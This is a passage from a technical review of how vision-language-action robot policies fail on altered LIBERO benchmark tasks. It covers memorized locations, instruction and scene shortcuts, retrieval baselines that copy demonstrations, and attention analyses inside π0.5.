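In LIBERO-CF's tests with different target objects, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both completed 0.0% of the requested tasks. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the original task instead in 97.6% of trials. π0 did so in 45.0%, so it completed neither task in more than half its trials. In those trials, it might have stopped above an empty patch of table, dropped the right object, or knocked something over. The 0% success rates for moved objects in LIBERO-PRO could include the same range of outcomes.

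In the suite with background objects as targets, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the original target in 37.1%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the gripper touched both objects in some trials. The contact counts help only a little because they don't record which object it touched first.

Knowing where the arm went doesn't always show why it went there. Suppose the salad dressing and the soup trade places, and the arm, told to fetch the dressing, picks up the soup. This could be a scene shortcut, or it could be an instruction shortcut, in which the word "dressing" sends the arm to the dressing's place in training. Both shortcuts lead to the same spot in this trial, so telling them apart requires a request for which they lead to different spots.

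## Where the arm goes when it fails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found requests for which the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut lead the arm to different places. They tested six policies in simulation and noted which object was nearest to the gripper when the gripper first closed. A trial counts as a reach if that object is the requested one, even if the robot then drops it. Accidental reaches are seldom counted, because across some 30,000 reaches the gripper was typically about 2 cm from the centre of the object and was more than 15 cm away in only 0.2%.

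### Swapping objects without changing the instruction

The main test used five LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the robot fetches alphabet soup, BBQ sauce, butter, chocolate pudding or orange juice. As in LIBERO-PRO, the requested object traded places with another one while the instruction stayed the same. Across 800 trials, five policies (π0, π0-FAST, SmolVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, a small model built for speed) never reached the requested object, and in 796 they first closed the gripper where it had been during training.

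π0.5 closed at the training place in 121 of 200 trials and reached the object in 42. In 14 of those 42, the swap had put the object on a spot where the robot fetches other products in their own tasks, so a memorized location could also explain the reach. That leaves 28 clear cases, or 14%.

The returns to the training place fit either shortcut, because the instruction is still the one that belongs to the scene.

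### Asking for another object in the same scene

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it, using the exact wording of that object's own task. This separates the shortcuts because an object can stand in one spot in its own task and in another when it is part of the background. Suppose the scene comes from the soup task and the instruction asks for the butter. A policy with the scene shortcut reaches for the soup. A policy with the instruction shortcut goes to where the butter stood in the butter task, although something else stands there now. A policy that finds the butter in the image goes to the butter.

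| Model | Trials | Closed where the scene's usual task takes place | Closed at the requested object's training place | Reached the requested object | Closed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

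OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA show the scene shortcut, and SmolVLA mostly does too. The three π models show the instruction shortcut, although π0.5 also followed the scene in 36 trials. The gripper ended on the object named in the instruction in only two of 1,000 trials.

The copies of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in this test were trained only on LIBERO-Object, where the scene determines the task, so they could learn the tasks with little use of the instruction. Broader training doesn't seem to fix this. A copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites never reached the requested object in 500 trials on LIBERO-PRO's new Object tasks.

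The same tasks show how the instruction shortcut can raise a policy's score. π0.5 completed 10.6% of these trials, close to the 11% in the corrected evaluation by Chen, Hou and colleagues. Nearly all of its successes came from one of the ten tasks, fetching the soup in the scene from the cream cheese task, which it completed 94% of the time. π0 and π0-FAST completed that task 94% and 98% of the time, respectively, and failed every trial of the other nine. The most likely reason is that the soup in that scene is where it was in training, so a policy that only looks up the memorized place succeeds.

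### How far the object moved

In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle in LIBERO-Goal to six new positions each and left the old places empty. The table shows the share of trials in which each policy reached the object.

| Distance moved | Trials | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 40 | 100% | 80% | 42.5% | 5% |
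| 20 to 30 cm | 40 | 55% | 50% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Over 30 cm | 100 | 24% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

π0 reached nothing that had moved more than 20 cm. This supports reading the limit of 0.2 units in *LIBERO-PRO* as 20 cm.

However, distance only roughly predicts whether π0.5 will reach the object. When the wine bottle stood 41.5 cm from its old position, π0.5 reached it in 7 of 10 trials at one spot and in none at another. The 55% for the middle range likewise combines two positions that π0.5 always reached, one that it reached in 2 of 10 trials, and one that it never reached.

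The decline was steeper on LIBERO-Object, where the researchers moved ten objects to six new places each. When an object had moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached it in 179 of 200 attempts. That fell to 16 of 143 for moves of 20 to 30 cm and 0 of 246 for longer moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback refines a movement near its end but seldom redirects it towards something far away.

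Reaching the object doesn't guarantee success. In the under-20 cm range, π0.5 reached the object every time but completed only 47.5% of the tasks. On the moved-object scenes of LIBERO-PRO's Spatial suite, all six policies reached the right bowl in at least 71% of trials, but their success rates ranged from 0% to 45.2%. Chen, Hou and colleagues point out that LIBERO-PRO moves the destination in some tasks, which may explain part of the gap. In those tasks, the arm can pick up the right bowl and carry it to where the plate used to be, a mistake that a record of the first grasp would not show.

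Near-zero success rates have had different causes. The arm went to the wrong object on LIBERO-Object, while on LIBERO-Spatial it usually went to the right one and failed later.

Reaching the target was much easier in the layout scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Each of the six policies reached it in between 87.7% and 94.5% of the 1,525 scenes, including OpenVLA-OFT, which almost never follows an object to a new place. Few of those scenes can have moved the target so far that a policy returning to the training position would miss it.

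### What the robot did in 381 trials

Recording only the first grasp leaves out everything the robot does afterwards. Chen, Hou and colleagues covered whole trials by having a person label videos of π0.5 in 381 altered tasks. The alterations included a new verb, a new object, a new destination, a reworded location, a swap of two objects and a shift of 10 cm. The annotator compared each video with the original task, the behaviour the change required, and the other tasks in the demonstrations.

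In 69% of trials the robot followed a familiar behaviour. It carried out the original task in 52%, a different demonstrated task in 15%, and a mix of pieces from several tasks in 1%. It met the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, a share the group later raised by retraining, and moved without any coherent plan in 4%.

The 69% share depends on which changes the researchers chose. The familiar behaviour can still be correct after a 10 cm shift or a reworded location, and excluding those 90 trials raises the share to 87%.

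Chen, Hou and colleagues also labelled the same 381 trials for GR00T N1.7, whose design differs from that of π0.5.

| Suite | Trials | π0.5, familiar behaviour | π0.5, met the change | GR00T N1.7, familiar behaviour | GR00T N1.7, met the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 120 | 51.7% | 42.5% | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| Object | 69 | 58.0% | 40.6% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Goal | 120 | 82.5% | 12.5% | 71.7% | 0.8% |
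| Long | 72 | 87.5% | 9.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| All | 381 | 69.3% | 26.5% | 73.2% | 13.6% |

GR00T N1.7 met the changed requirement about half as often as π0.5. It also collapsed more often, showing no recognizable plan in 13% of trials. Most of these collapses came on the Goal suite, where they occurred in 27.5% of GR00T's trials. Familiar behaviour was still the most common outcome for both models in every suite.

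The labels rest on one person's judgement, so a second annotator labelled 117 of π0.5's trials independently. On whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour, the two agreed in 90.6% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random, at their usual frequencies. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers report $\kappa=0.78$, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement.

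The finer distinctions are less reliable, as agreement fell to 73.5% and $\kappa$ to 0.61 with all seven original labels. An automatic check supports the labels on the Goal suite. For 87 of the 99 familiar-behaviour trials that the researchers could compare, the most similar demonstration came from the task the annotator had named.

What the robot did when it failed depended on how the instruction had changed. When the researchers altered only the verb in a Goal instruction, π0.5 stuck to the original task in 27 of 33 trials. When they altered several parts of the instruction at once, it carried out another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 trials and the requested one in none. A policy that ignored language would mostly have stuck to the original task, so the instruction was influencing which task π0.5 performed. In the Spatial suite, however, the robot took the bowl to its usual place in all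 30 trials, although the instruction named a new destination.

Those 30 trials don't show which shortcut the policy used. The new instruction appeared in none of the demonstrations, and the most similar one that did was probably the original, which differed only in the destination. A policy that looks up the most similar instruction would therefore behave the same as one that ignores instructions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the exact wording of another demonstrated task.

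### Tracking whatever stands in the old place

After the 10 cm shift, the arm usually followed the object to its new position, so π0.5 doesn't simply replay a fixed movement. But when Chen, Hou and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one, π0.5 went to the old position in 25 of 30 trials and picked up the object that was now there.

They then combined the two changes in nine trials, swapping the requested object with another and placing the replacement 10 cm from the requested object's original position. Each time, the arm went to the replacement's shifted position and picked it up. If π0.5 were replaying fixed coordinates, the gripper would have closed beside the replacement. If it were looking for the requested object, the arm would have gone to that object's new position.

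Chen, Hou and colleagues call this pattern instruction-action binding. The instruction selects a familiar family of movements, and vision adjusts how the arm carries them out. So a policy can respond to both words and images and still reach for the wrong object.

A simple rule reproduces most of these results. As before, let $\bar p$ be the requested object's training place, and let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the current positions of all the objects on the table. The arm goes to

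$$p_j \ \text{ with } \ j=\arg\min_i |p_i-\bar p|, \quad \text{if } |p_j-\bar p|\le\rho,$$

and to $\bar p$ itself otherwise. In words, the arm takes whatever stands nearest to the old place, provided it is within a distance $\rho$, and closes on the empty spot if nothing is. The name of the object matters only for finding $\bar p$. The rule covers the shifted object, the swapped object and the shifted newcomer, and also the trial in which Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing and the gripper closed on nothing. The distance $\rho$ would have to be well over 10 cm for π0.5 and only a few centimetres for OpenVLA-OFT, which rarely reached an object at any new position.

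Zhang and colleagues' results for the alphabet soup partly fit the rule. π0.5 reached the soup in 29 of 30 trials when they moved only the soup, by less than 20 cm, but in 21 of 50 when they swapped it with an object 17.9 cm away. This suggests that an object in the old place draws the arm away from the soup, though the directions of the moves also differed.

The rule predicts that π0.5 would never have reached the swapped soup, but π0.5 reached it in 42% of trials. It also reached the wine bottle more than 40 cm away. π0.5 must therefore sometimes find the named object in the image, while π0 shows little sign of doing so. The records are not enough to tell whether π0.5 detects the object in the other trials and goes elsewhere anyway. Both groups investigated this by altering signals inside the network.

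### Heavier objects

If vision adjusts a familiar movement to an object's position, it might also adjust the movement to other properties, such as weight. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested this in LIBERO, where every object has a density of 100 kilograms per cubic metre. A carton of milk therefore weighs 31.7 grams, about as much as an empty one. Xu gave containers the weight of realistic contents, which brought the carton to 308.9 grams, and ran six policies for 20 trials per task and set-up.

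For 13 tasks with closed containers, only the instruction could indicate the weight. Xu compared four set-ups: the original wording, a neutral rewording ("carton of milk"), an "empty carton of milk" at the usual weight, and a "full carton of milk" at a higher weight. With full containers, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. Most of that loss came from the wording, since no policy's success rate was more than 8 points lower in the "full" set-up than in the "empty" one. π0.5 stayed within 5 points of its original score in every set-up.

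A policy could tolerate the weight because it lifts more carefully or because its usual lift happens to be good enough. Xu looked at the ten movements that the policy commands immediately after the grasp. For any two trials, $d$ is the root-mean-square difference between these movements. The test compares the average difference between original trials $O$ and altered trials $X$ with the average difference within each group:

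$$R=\frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac12(\bar d_{OO}+\bar d_{XX})}$$

If $R$ is about 1, the altered trials differ from the originals no more than repeated trials differ from one another. For the vertical movement, $R$ was between 0.97 and 1.06 for five of the six policies under every change of wording. For SmolVLA, it was between 1.35 and 1.40. SmolVLA lifted more slowly with the full carton, as people do with heavier things, but it also lifted more slowly after the neutral rewording and when the carton was "empty", so the change in its movement came from the wording and not the weight.

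For another ten tasks, Xu showed coffee or soup in open mugs and bowls and made the containers 8 to 25 times heavier. π0-FAST's success rate fell from 93% to 74% and π0.5's from 90% to 77%. π0-FAST ($R=1.33$) and VLA-JEPA ($R=1.15$), a model that also learns to predict future states, lifted the heavier containers faster instead of more slowly. No set-up showed the contents at the original weight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the weight from that of the unfamiliar picture.

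Xu asks whether policies adapt their motions or replay learned ones. The results suggest that they replay the lift, but the LIBERO demonstrations gave them no chance to learn anything else. No two objects in the demonstrations look the same but differ tenfold in weight, and the people steering the robot never had to lift a full carton with extra care. The test also measures only whether the policies anticipate the weight, because ten movements leave little time to react once the arm meets the load.

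### Successful trials also change

The records so far mostly describe failures. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) looked only at successful trials and asked whether the robot still moved the same way when the scene changed. They ran π0.5 and VLANeXt, an open VLA, on all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, and OpenVLA-OFT only on the Spatial suite. They measured how long each trial took, how far the hand travelled, how much the gripper opened and closed in total, and the hand's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes).

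With a moved camera on the Spatial suite, π0.5 and VLANeXt had almost the same success rate, but their successful trials looked quite different. The table gives the typical change from the standard scenes.

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Distance the hand travelled | +6.1% | −3.0% |
| Total gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |
| Average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |

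In one successful π0.5 trial, the robot dropped the bowl and picked it up again, which the success rate doesn't measure. Across all 63 combinations of model, suite and change, larger drops in success were moderately correlated with larger increases in gripper movement (rank correlation 0.56) and duration (0.52). The distance the hand travelled was almost uncorrelated with the drop (−0.03).

The arm's route may therefore change less than its grasp. When OpenVLA-OFT started from a new pose, total gripper movement in its successful trials rose by 79.5%, while the hand travelled 1.3% less. These results fit an arm that heads for its usual place and then needs several attempts to grasp. They also fit a policy that finds the object but grasps it clumsily, because the target was usually still at its training place.

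Looking only at successes can bias the sample, because a change of scene can turn a messy success into a failure, which is then excluded. On LIBERO-Goal, total gripper movement varied 28% less across π0.5's successful trials under new lighting than across those in the standard scenes. Higham and colleagues suggest that trials in which the robot would normally have recovered from a bad grasp may have failed, which would leave mainly the clean ones.

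## How well copying the demonstrations scores

In most LIBERO-Plus scenes, the target is in the same place as in training, so a policy that only reused demonstrated movements might still succeed. Grachev and colleagues built and tested such a policy in November 2026. It stores the demonstrations, finds the moments most similar to the robot's current observation, and averages the movements that followed them. With no policy training, it completed 91.7% of trials on standard LIBERO. On a sample of 420 LIBERO-Plus scenes, it completed 82.4%, a higher rate than seven of the nine VLAs in the same test.

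### Looking up an action

Researchers call this method retrieval. The memory holds every second frame from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, about 137,000 frames in all, each stored with the action chunk that followed it. When the robot needs a new chunk, the program computes a distance between the current observation $q$ and every stored frame $i$:

$$d(q,i)=\sum_r \frac{w_r}{s_r}\,d_r(q,i)$$

The sum runs over the camera images, the arm's position readings, the instruction, the time since the trial began, and what the robot observed shortly before. Dividing by $s_r$, a typical distance between stored frames, puts images and position readings on a common scale, and $w_r$ sets how much each kind of information counts. ResNet-18, a small network trained to classify photographs and not trained on robot data, turns the images into features.

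The program keeps the $k$ closest frames, with at most one per demonstration, because otherwise nearly identical frames from one recording could fill the list. Closer frames get larger weights, and the new chunk is the weighted average of the stored chunks $\mathbf a_i$:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{-d(q,i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d(q,j)/\tau}},\qquad \pi(q)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf a_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the closest frame outweighs the others. With $\tau=0.1$, two neighbours at distances 0.2 and 0.4 have exponentials $e^{-2}=0.135$ and $e^{-4}=0.018$, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the hand moved 10 mm forward in the closer demonstration and 2 mm in the other, the robot moves it 9 mm.

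Averaging several good movements can produce a bad one. If half the demonstrators passed a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the bottle. The version that scored 91.7% uses 13 neighbours and gives less weight to those outside the most common pattern of movement. It also looks up a new chunk at every time step and blends the overlapping predictions. A simpler version compares only images, searches only the demonstrations of the instructed task, and carries out a whole chunk from 8 neighbours before looking up the next.

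Grachev and colleagues tuned settings such as $k$ by running the policy in the simulator on ten of the 50 official starting states per task, so the tuning overlapped with the test. The policy scored 91.6% on the other 40 states, which suggests that the overlap barely inflated the result.

### Nine VLAs on the same scenes

The sample has 60 LIBERO-Plus scenes for each of the seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates, and its last column shows the difference in percentage points.

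| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | −12.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% | −14.9 |
| Retrieval, all information | 91.7% | 82.4% | −9.3 |
| Retrieval, trained image features | 93.0% | 81.7% | −11.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% | −14.6 |
| Retrieval, images only | 88.7% | 75.5% | −13.2 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% | −23.1 |
| Evo-1 | 95.4% | 71.4% | −24.0 |
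| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% | −30.0 |
| π0 | 71.9% | 42.9% | −29.0 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% | −54.3 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% | −64.8 |

On standard LIBERO, retrieval scored below most of the VLAs. Most of its gap to π0.5 came from the Long suite (81.4% against 96.2%) and the Spatial suite (88.0% against 97.0%). Its advantage was that its score fell little when the scenes changed. With 420 scenes, chance can move a score near 82% by almost 4 points either way, so its small lead over GR00T N1.7 could be due to chance, but its lead over the lower half of the table is far too large for that.

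Several of those weak scores reflect the particular trained copies tested more than the models themselves. Grachev and colleagues note that some public copies, especially those of π0 and SmolVLA, fall short of their published results. *StateMem* (2026), for example, lists SmolVLA at 88.8% on standard LIBERO. The π0-FAST copy beat its published score on standard LIBERO but completed no trials with sensor noise, where Fei and colleagues had measured 75.8%. Without these three models, retrieval beats four of the other six VLAs.

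The results by kind of change follow the division between changes that preserve the demonstrated movement and changes that may not.

| Kind of change | Retrieval, all information | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| Starting pose | 58% | 78% | 63% |
| Instruction | 98% | 92% | 87% |
| Light | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| Background | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| Sensor noise | 92% | 83% | 85% |
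| Layout | 67% | 83% | 72% |

Retrieval fell clearly behind π0.5 only with new starting poses and new layouts, the two categories where a demonstrated movement can be wrong. Each score comes from 60 scenes and can vary by about 12 points by chance, so these gaps are suggestive at best.

The weighting formula probably explains why changes of appearance do so little harm. Suppose dimmer light adds the same amount $c$ to the distance from every stored frame. The factor $e^{-c/\tau}$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels, so the weights don't change and the robot makes the same movement as under normal light. The actual program raises the temperature when distances grow, which evens out the weights somewhat, but the same frames remain closest. The output is always a blend of movements people demonstrated, whereas a network can respond to an unfamiliar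 image with a movement nobody demonstrated.

### Which ingredients matter

Grachev and colleagues removed one part of the policy at a time and repeated the 2,000 LIBERO trials.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 81.4% | 91.7% |
| Nearest frame only | 77.2% | 90.6% | 86.2% | 60.4% | 78.6% |
| A tenth of the demonstrations | 83.8% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 48.6% | 77.4% |
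| No instruction | 77.6% | 99.6% | 8.8% | 72.4% | 64.6% |
| Images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels | 79.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 58.6% | 57.2% |

With a tenth of the data, about four demonstrations per task, copying still completed more than three quarters of the trials. The test scenes are so similar to the training scenes that a few recordings nearly cover them. Even raw 16 by 16 thumbnails were enough to score 91% on the Goal suite, but they failed completely on Object. Removing the arm's position readings, the time or the recent history changed the average score by less than half a point.

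Like the version without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT failed on Goal and kept most of its success in the other three suites when Fang, Feng and colleagues gave it no instruction. Any policy that learned to act on the picture alone would score much the same way, so the resemblance doesn't mean that OpenVLA-OFT contains a lookup table.

### How close the VLAs' own movements are

A high retrieval score shows that reused movements are enough to pass most of the benchmark's trials, but not that VLAs themselves reuse movements. To investigate whether they do, Grachev and colleagues took each state that a VLA reached during its LIBERO trials and compared the VLA's chunk with the average of the eight nearest demonstrated chunks from the same task. They measured the similarity with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. Chunks from human demonstrations kept out of the memory scored 0.78. The VLAs scored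 between 0.63 and 0.93, and five of the eight that allowed the comparison scored higher than the human chunks.

They also measured the distance from each chunk to the single nearest training chunk. The typical squared distance for the VLAs was 0.62 to 0.99 times that for the human chunks. Every VLA stayed closer to its training data than a new human demonstration would, though the difference is negligible for the model at 0.99.

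This is weaker evidence of copying than it may appear. Each person's movements include small hesitations and detours that no model could predict, and a network trained by imitation tends to smooth them out. A policy that had learned to find the bottle would also move smoothly, and in a scene that matches training, its movements would lie near the average of the demonstrations. The comparison covers only standard LIBERO, where finding the bottle and going to where it stood in training require the same motion. Repeating the comparison with moved objects would distinguish finding the bottle from repeating a memorized motion.

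### Retrieval with a VLA's own features

Grachev and colleagues also replaced ResNet-18 with each VLA's own vision-language network, or backbone. They used image features from one layer of the backbone to find the nearest demonstrated frames, and ignored the action head, the part of the VLA that produces movements. The table shows success rates on the LIBERO-Plus sample for six of the nine models.

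| Model | Lookup, backbone before LIBERO fine-tuning | Lookup, backbone after fine-tuning | Full VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 65.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 52.6% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 62.4% | 78.1% | 64.5% |
| SmolVLA | 45.0% | 69.3% | 27.9% |
| π0-FAST | 58.3% | 74.0% | 25.7% |
| π0 | 56.7% | 2.4% | 42.9% |

Fine-tuning improved the lookup on LIBERO-Plus for seven of the eight backbones that it changed. (GR00T N1.7 keeps its backbone frozen.) With the fine-tuned features, the lookup beat the complete model on LIBERO-Plus in four of nine cases, by up to 48 points. On standard LIBERO it did so in two cases, SmolVLA and π0-FAST. Grachev and colleagues suggest that the action heads of these models don't use all the relevant information in the backbone. That is a reasonable reading for X-VLA, but a poor public copy of SmolVLA or π0-FAST would produce the same gap.

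π0 is the exception in the other direction. On standard LIBERO, lookup with its backbone fell from 86.9% to 17.9% after fine-tuning, although the complete model scored 71.9%. Its fine-tuned features form one cluster per task. The nearest frame still comes from the right task but often from the wrong moment, and the typical error in timing nearly doubled, from 2.8% to 5.2% of the length of a trial. The complete π0 must get its timing from elsewhere, perhaps from other layers or from the arm's position readings. So a lookup in one layer measures how easily similar moments can be found there, which is different from what the policy does with them.

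To detect such a collapse without running the robot, Grachev and colleagues propose a measure they call local action consistency. For a frame from a demonstration outside the memory, it compares the chunk that followed with the chunks of the eight nearest frames:

$$\mathrm{LAC}=1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference from the nearest frames' chunks}}{\text{mean squared difference from all chunks of the same task}}$$

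A value of 0 means that similar-looking frames predict the movement no better than random moments of the task. π0's fine-tuned features scored 0.55, and all the others scored between 0.76 and 0.88. Across the features that had not been trained on the test demonstrations, the measure correlated well with retrieval success ($r=0.78$), but it did not reliably rank features of similar quality. Training a simple adjustment of the ResNet-18 features to raise this measure produced the version of the policy that scored 93.0%.

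### Earlier lookup policies

Retrieval could compete with trained policies well before VLAs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues, 2021) introduced VINN, which adapts an image network to the demonstrations without using their actions, then averages the actions of the nearest frames with the same kind of softmax weights. A mobile robot with 71 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors had to open three familiar cabinets. VINN succeeded in 80% of 30 trials, compared with 53.3% for a network trained on the same image features and 0% for a network trained end to end from images to actions.

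Then they covered parts of one cabinet. With the signs and handle hidden, VINN opened the door in 7 of 10 trials and the trained network in 1. With a nearby bin also covered, VINN succeeded in 5 trials and the network in none. With every landmark covered, both methods failed every time. In this test, copying handled changes in appearance better than a network trained on the same features.

He, Liu and colleagues, in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, a workshop paper of 2025, went further and argued that some trained networks are lookup tables in all but name. They studied the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action sequence remains, much as π0 does with flow matching. Such policies often have more than 100 million parameters and learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. He and colleagues trained one to grasp a cup with a physical arm,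 using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different position each time. They scored each run by how closely it followed one particular demonstration:

$$S=1-\frac{\text{distance from the run to the closest demonstration}}{\text{distance from that demonstration to the next closest}}$$

If a run stays 0.5 cm from the closest demonstration and the next demonstration is 10 cm from that one, $S$ is 0.95. A run halfway between the two would score 0.5. When the cup stood at a training position, the policy almost exactly replayed the matching demonstration. When it stood between four training positions, the policy replayed one of the four demonstrations instead of blending them. When the researchers replaced the third-person view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced one of the demonstrated sequences.

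The cups placed between training positions are stronger evidence than the animal pictures, because in the picture test the cup stayed at a training position and the policy also had a wrist camera. In two of seven disturbed scenes, the diffusion policy replayed the wrong demonstration. He et al. claim only that the policy recalls demonstrated sequences, not that the sequences it recalls are useful.

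The Action Lookup Table, an alternative to the diffusion policy from He and colleagues, explicitly retrieves stored actions. Its encoder learns to place two distorted versions of the same frame close together and different frames far apart. At run time, the method finds the closest stored frame and returns its action sequence, or raises a warning if no frame is similar enough. It grasped the cup at every training position, as the diffusion policy did, but needed 0.009 seconds per decision instead of 2.65 and 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes. The warning needs careful tuning, and He and colleagues think the method probably won't scale to large datasets.

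### Memorization depends on the amount of data

The mathematics of diffusion training explains why such a network might memorize. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, start from the known result that, for a finite set of stored actions $a_i$, the ideal answer to the training problem has an exact formula. Leaving out a scaling factor, the ideal network pulls a noisy action $x$ towards

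$$\sum_i w_i\,a_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\|x-a_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-a_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the current noise level. This is the same softmax average as in retrieval, with the noise in the role of the temperature. Say the stored movements are 0 cm and 10 cm and $x$ is 4 cm. At $\sigma=10$ cm the two weights are nearly equal and the pull is towards 4.8 cm. At $\sigma=1$ cm, the weight on the 0 cm movement exceeds 0.9999. As the noise shrinks, the process therefore ends on a stored action.

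Real networks only approximate this formula, and their errors let them produce new actions. How much they do so depends on the data. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy on an artificial task in which every situation had four correct actions. Given 1,000 examples with one recorded action per situation, the policy produced only the recorded action. With 100,000 examples, it produced all four and almost never reproduced a training action.

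VLAs have seen far more data than a policy trained on 30 cups. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (ICLR 2026), the later version of the lookup-table study, trained three kinds of policy on the same demonstrations. The diffusion policy memorized the demonstrations. ACT, a smaller network that predicts whole chunks of actions, blended them but broke down in unfamiliar scenes. The pretrained VLA GR00T also blended them, and it coped with unfamiliar scenes. The group's conference slides, *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2026), describe GR00T's behaviour in those scenes as a mix of interpolation and memorization, so the lookup-table account only partly fits VLAs.

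### Copying when objects really move

Copying does much worse on benchmarks with more variation. Mishra and Manchester tested a policy that reproduces the nearest demonstrated action on Robomimic, a set of simulated tasks in which the policy receives the objects' positions as numbers. The policy succeeded in 2% of trials at moving a can, 14% at fitting a square nut on a peg, 1% at a two-armed handover and 7% at hanging a tool. The equivalent policy reached 78.6% on LIBERO. The encodings and action formats differ, but such a wide gap suggests that LIBERO is unusually easy to pass by copying.

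On the can task, a smoothed lookup based on the formula above scored 29%, while trained diffusion policies scored 96% and 100%. Mishra and Manchester think this is because the can starts in a much wider range of positions than the objects in other tasks. If so, the trained networks had learned something about reaching for a can at a new position that neither lookup could reproduce from the same demonstrations.

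None of the studies discussed here tested a retrieval policy on swapped objects. Grachev and colleagues leave new object placements to future work, and the cup experiments had only one object to grasp. The images-only version of retrieval would be a natural comparison for the VLAs that returned to the training place. When the instruction is to fetch the salad dressing, it searches only the dressing's demonstrations, so its design should make it follow the instruction shortcut and go where the dressing used to be. The version that ignores instructions should follow the scene shortcut.

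That prediction could fail because the stored movements are relative to the hand and the policy takes a new observation after every chunk. A few reused movements in a row could therefore carry the gripper somewhere no demonstration went. If retrieval did return to the training place nearly every time, it would match what Zhang and colleagues recorded for every policy they tested except π0.5. A lookup then couldn't explain the cases where π0.5 clearly did reach the swapped object.

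## Experiments inside the network

When an object had swapped places with another, π0.5 sometimes reached it but usually closed its gripper where the object had been in training. Zhang and colleagues measured the signals inside the network and then changed them to find out whether π0.5 fails to locate the object or locates it but goes elsewhere.

### Where an object's name directs attention

A VLA's network works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a patch of an image, a piece of the instruction or a movement to predict. Tokens exchange information through attention, in which each token assigns weights to the others and takes in a weighted average of their contents. Zhang and colleagues moved an object and measured how much weight the tokens of its name gave to the patches that now showed it. They divided this by the weight of an average patch, so a value of 1 means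 that the name's tokens gave the object's patches no more weight than average.

They began with PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all descend. When they moved a wine bottle, PaliGemma's attention from the bottle's name shifted from the old position to the new one. Of the three robot policies, only π0.5 showed a similar shift, with the share of attention on the new position rising from 0% to 30%. The table gives averages over nine moved objects. Its last column controls for objects that attract attention merely because they stand out in the picture, whatever name the instruction contains.

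| Policy, fine-tuned on LIBERO | Attention to the object from its own name | Attention to it from another object's name |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The difference between π0.5 and the other two models, π0 and π0-FAST, appears during robot pretraining, before fine-tuning on LIBERO. After pretraining, π0.5's attention to the moved object was about as strong as PaliGemma's, while in π0 and π0-FAST it had fallen below the image average. Fine-tuning all three on the same LIBERO demonstrations didn't eliminate the difference. LIBERO's narrow data therefore can't have broken the link between name and object in π0. The pretraining of π0.5 added web data and data from other robots, which may have preserved the link, but the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify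 the cause.

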